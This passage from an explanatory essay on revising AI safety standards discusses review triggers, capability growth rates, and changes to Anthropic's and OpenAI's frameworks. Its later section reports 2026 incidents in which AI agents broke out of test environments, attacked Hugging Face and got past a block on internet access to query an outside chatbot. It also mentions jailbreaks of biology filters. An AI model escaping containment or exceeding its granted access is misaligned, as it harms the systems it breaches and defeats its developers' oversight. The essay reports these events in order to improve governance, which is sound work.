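| Refused users can't get the same help elsewhere | A freely downloadable model gives equally good answers | Loosen, or extend the rule to such models |
| The filter rarely blocks legitimate work | It refuses more than 1 in 200 ordinary biology questions | Narrow the filter |

The numbers are judgements, and another committee might choose different ones, but agreeing on them is much easier before anyone knows which companies they will hurt.

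The committee also sets a deadline for reviewing the standard, in case nobody is looking for the findings in the table, and decides who may reopen the text. If only the chair can, a chair who drafted the requirement can avoid acting on an unwelcome result. A safer rule would let any three members, or a named outside body such as AISI, declare that a trigger has been met. Companies' own frameworks rarely work like this. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody else can force a revision, although since April 2026 the trust has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports.

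Finally, the committee publishes its reasons for every change, next to the old wording. Anthropic does this fairly well. Its policy ends with a log of changes since 2023, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original text of safety goals the company has met or altered. One goal, set in February 2026 for January 2027, was to build an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to the page, Anthropic finished on 6 October and removed the goal 13 days later. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

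### Two sample triggers

For the invented biology filter, a trigger for tightening might read:

> If outside testers find a universal jailbreak for the filter in under 20 hours of work, on frontier models from two developers within six months, the committee must reopen this requirement within 14 days. Until it decides, developers must give detailed answers about dangerous organisms only to users whose identity and employer they have checked.

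A trigger for loosening might read:

> The committee must reopen this requirement within 60 days if two conditions are met. The first is that two independent, preregistered trials each rule out a rise of more than 50 per cent in novices' success at the committee's set laboratory tasks. The second is that current models score no higher on the committee's biology test than the models used in the trials. The filter stays in force until the committee decides.

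Tightening the standard requires less evidence than loosening it and takes effect sooner, because an unnecessary identity check inconveniences some biologists for a few weeks, while a broken filter could help someone do permanent harm. A committee may prefer one error to the other, as long as it states that preference beforehand.

The loosening trigger must also be achievable, or the precaution is permanent in practice. Suppose the filter makes no difference to novices. If only 6 per cent of volunteers complete the task, as in the biological uplift trial, researchers would need about 3,000 volunteers for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 50 per cent rise in the completion rate. If half complete it, they would need only about 190. The committee should therefore set tasks of moderate difficulty, even though success at those tasks is weaker evidence about real weapons. The comparison with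 current models guards against relying on an outdated trial.

Vague wording in a safety standard leads to disputes about what it requires. In February 2026, safety experts accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that its own framework required, after its GPT-5.3-Codex model reached the "High" level for cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it said the model hadn't shown. Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute resumed in July because the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked on their own for days. Defining long-range autonomy in the framework as a number of hours of independent work would have settled the dispute.

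### How long a standard can wait

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. In May, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months using METR's stricter measure of 80 per cent success. In June, Anthropic wrote that the length was doubling "roughly every four months".

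If a trend continues, task length grows by a factor of 2 to the power of (review period ÷ doubling time).

| Doubling time | Six months | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 4 | 17 | 295 | 1.5 million |
| Four months | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 33,000 |
| 196 days | 1.9 | 3.6 | 13 | 640 |

The US dietary guidelines follow a five-year cycle. The figures in the five-year column range from 640 to 1.5 million, which is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast. The measurements are also uncertain. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March cut recent models' results by up to a fifth. At four months per doubling, a model that manages 16-hour tasks today would manage tasks of about 524,000 hours in five years. That is about 260 working years, and nobody knows what such a task would be.

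A model that completes tasks eight times as long does not pose eight times the risk. A model that succeeds half the time may be good enough for an attacker who can retry, but useless to one who gets a single chance. Many harms also require materials, money or access that the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't provide. Risk may also rise in steps. If an attack takes an expert 40 hours, the doubling in task length that takes a model past 40 hours matters a great deal, while the next doubling may add little. Task length is therefore a reasonable guide to how soon a committee's understanding of AI will be out of date, but a poor guide to how much stricter the rules should then be.

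A committee can also work backwards from how much growth a requirement could withstand. Suppose members think it would still fit if tasks became four times as long. Those two doublings would take about six months at the fastest rate in the table, eight at the middle one and 13 at the slowest. If rewriting the text takes three months, the review should start after about three, five or ten months. Six months is a defensible compromise for requirements tied to what models can do, such as a list of dangerous capabilities. A duty to keep logs or protect whistleblowers can wait two or three years, much as stable recommendations in a living guideline are left alone.

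The pace of AI progress can change between reviews. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal work and estimated that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* On the central estimate, a six-month review period in late 2026 would cover as much progress as about 11 months did before October 2025. The estimate covers only one company's benchmark scores, but it is a good reason to set triggers for a review as well as a date.

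### Review clauses in the EU and California

The review periods in existing rules vary widely. The last column of the table assumes a four-month doubling time.

| Rule | Reviewer | Longest gap | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | European Commission | None set | No limit |
| EU code of practice | AI Office | Two years | 64-fold |
| SB 53's definitions | California's Department of Technology | One year | 8-fold |
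| Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic | Six months | 2.8-fold |

Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, such as when algorithms become more efficient. It can do so by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission could therefore change the threshold fairly quickly, but it has no deadline to decide and hasn't yet done so.

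By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company could tell before training a model that the law would apply. The department can't change the definitions itself, so an outdated one stays in force until the legislature amends it. The problem may also spread, since Ziosi reports that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Each state would have to correct a copied definition separately.

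The better clause would combine the two by setting a yearly deadline for a decision and giving an agency the power to make it. The legislature could keep a veto.

SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year and to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. This is the closest any law in force comes to requiring developers to explain a revision. But it covers only the framework a company publishes under the law, and Anthropic's is a separate document from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy.

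### A test for honest revision

Standard-setters may revise a rule in response to evidence, or they may remove it because it has become inconvenient and cite evidence as a pretext. The revised standard may read the same either way, but three questions help to tell the two cases apart.

*Did anyone name the reason for the revision beforehand?* If a company wrote the reason down two years earlier, it can't have invented it to fit its current difficulties. A revision prompted by a real surprise can fail this test and still be right, but it then needs to do better on the other two.

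The decision to revise a standard should depend partly on whether outsiders can see the new evidence. Some of it, such as the details of an attack, will be secret for good reason. In that case, an independent reviewer with full access is an acceptable substitute for public scrutiny, provided the reviewer can publish any disagreement.

A rule used to justify relaxing a safety standard should also lead to tightening it when the evidence points the other way. If weak safeguards at a rival justify relaxing a requirement, strong safeguards at a rival should justify raising it. A principle that is only ever used to relax standards is probably not the real reason for relaxing them.

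OpenAI's April 2025 framework named in advance a reason for changing the company's requirements. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could adjust them if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk didn't increase. But the clause worked in only one direction, since it didn't require OpenAI to do anything if a rival had better safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split on the update as a whole, and that several praised the company for publishing it voluntarily.

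The EU had good evidence for postponing its duties on high-risk AI systems, since anyone could see that the harmonised standards were missing. But the original AI Act hadn't named late standards as a ground for delay.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

The best-known loosening so far came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the implied promise to pause. Anthropic had previously called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Under an earlier version, it could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. In version 3.0, the company kept its existing protections but moved the harder ones into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not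 promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials finished after stronger models had appeared.
- Governments acted slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
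- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. A RAND report on protecting model weights had called its top security level "currently not possible".

The policy also says that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an independent assessment by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, gives another plausible reason: crossing a threshold could mean a very costly pause, so the old rules gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

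Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by an AI company worthless. He objects that people had relied on the promises when making important decisions. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will weaken their own pledges without offering anything in return. They also doubt that a published report admitting high risk would get the same reaction as a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger. Even so, they ended up more positive than they began, because they thought a pause was unlikely anyway and preferred an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep.

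Anthropic can partly defend its revision as one made for a reason it had named beforehand. The first version of its policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. But Anthropic changed the rule because of a forecast and didn't claim that such a case had occurred. It concedes in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen".

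Most of the evidence was public, including the political climate and the RAND report. Competition can also lead Anthropic to tighten its rules. Anthropic now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead, or if every relevant competitor can make a strong case for safety and Anthropic can't match them. But it requires "clear" or "strong" evidence before tightening its rules, whereas it loosened them because it expected a problem.

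The change looks much more like a candid statement of what Anthropic was willing to do than a discovery that the old rule was wrong. The company told the press that the change reflected "heightened competition", according to Firstpost. Its later conduct supports the claim that it wants rules for everyone. In November its chief executive proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI that improves itself (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*), though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

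### The moving threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a harder case. Until February 2026, the nearest level was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to make an "affirmative case", an argument identifying the risks from models with aims of their own and explaining how the company had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed that level, but said this was hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, Anthropic's rewritten policy replaced the level with a more demanding one and removed the commitment to make an affirmative case.

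The timing doesn't prove a motive, since the company was rewriting the whole policy. Still, a named trigger should prevent this pattern, in which a developer approaches a line and then moves it further away.

Anthropic revised the new threshold in April and again on 8 July. It now counts as crossed if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. The July revision narrowed the trigger by making clear that a steady or slowing pace wouldn't count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic sensibly explained that it wanted to detect research that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

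Anthropic's August risk report covered a date one week after that revision. Its public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed the threshold. A threshold of exactly two is of little use when the estimates are this imprecise.

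On 10 November Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models. It could do this because the definition includes the word "expect". Other standards could usefully borrow this wording, because a trigger based on benchmark results goes off only after the research that produced them. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could help others go faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

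The declaration counts against the suspicion that Anthropic kept changing the threshold to avoid meeting it. But the consequences of meeting it have also become milder. Meeting the threshold now leads to published goals, more internal monitoring and, if the company redacts its risk report heavily, an outside review. It leads to a delay only in the competitive situations described above. Milder consequences make a company more likely to admit that it has met a threshold, but they are also less likely to protect anyone.

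### Rule changes after the 2026 break-outs

OpenAI tightened its safety rules in response to the agents that broke out of test environments in mid-2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out its highest cyber risk level, "Critical", for a coming model called Astra. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks and would introduce security safeguards earlier in development. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 18 November it was training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring all internal uses that involved tools.

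Anthropic's models had also breached outside systems during tests. By the end of August, the company had announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In the autumn, it began working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to an employee's.

OpenAI had named part of its reason for the revision years earlier, when its framework set out a Critical level and stronger safeguards for any model that reached it, but it had not named a model's escape as a trigger. The company insisted that the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack, but some of them clearly address what went wrong. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped, and OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for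 the most capable training runs.

The August changes weren't enough. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a block on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, and the company paused more of its work. A committee that tightens a rule after an incident should therefore set an early date, perhaps three months away, to check whether the new version works.

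### Who pays for a change

OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power a training run needs, so a run that would have cost $100 million costs about $120 million. OpenAI pays the difference, while the benefit goes mostly to people outside the company. Once the publicity fades, someone at OpenAI will have a good reason to ask whether the monitoring could be reduced.

Suppose a safeguard costs a developer 10 a year and prevents expected harm of 50, of which the developer would bear only 5. Dropping it saves the developer a net 5 but exposes everyone else to 45 in expected harm. Companies therefore usually find it easier to loosen the rules they write for themselves than to tighten them, and tightening tends to require an incident, a law or pressure from rivals.

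Officials can face the opposite incentives. If they relax a rule and an attack follows, the press can blame them. If they keep a useless rule, the burden is spread across millions of people who may never notice it. NIST's password rules, for example, lasted from 2004 to 2017, and office workers lost a few minutes at a time to them. Legislatures face different incentives because a strict bill imposes large costs on a few companies that can afford to fight it, as California found with SB 1047.

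A committee should work out which way its rule is likely to drift and make changes in that direction harder. For a company's framework, one executive could be allowed to tighten a requirement immediately, while loosening it would need 60 days' public notice and the agreement of a reviewer who doesn't gain from the savings. For a government rule, an expiry date would make officials justify the requirement or let it lapse. Expiry dates suit rules against repairable harms, such as most fraud. They are a bad default for a rule against releasing dangerous model weights, because if a committee missed the renewal deadline, the weights could be released and never recovered.
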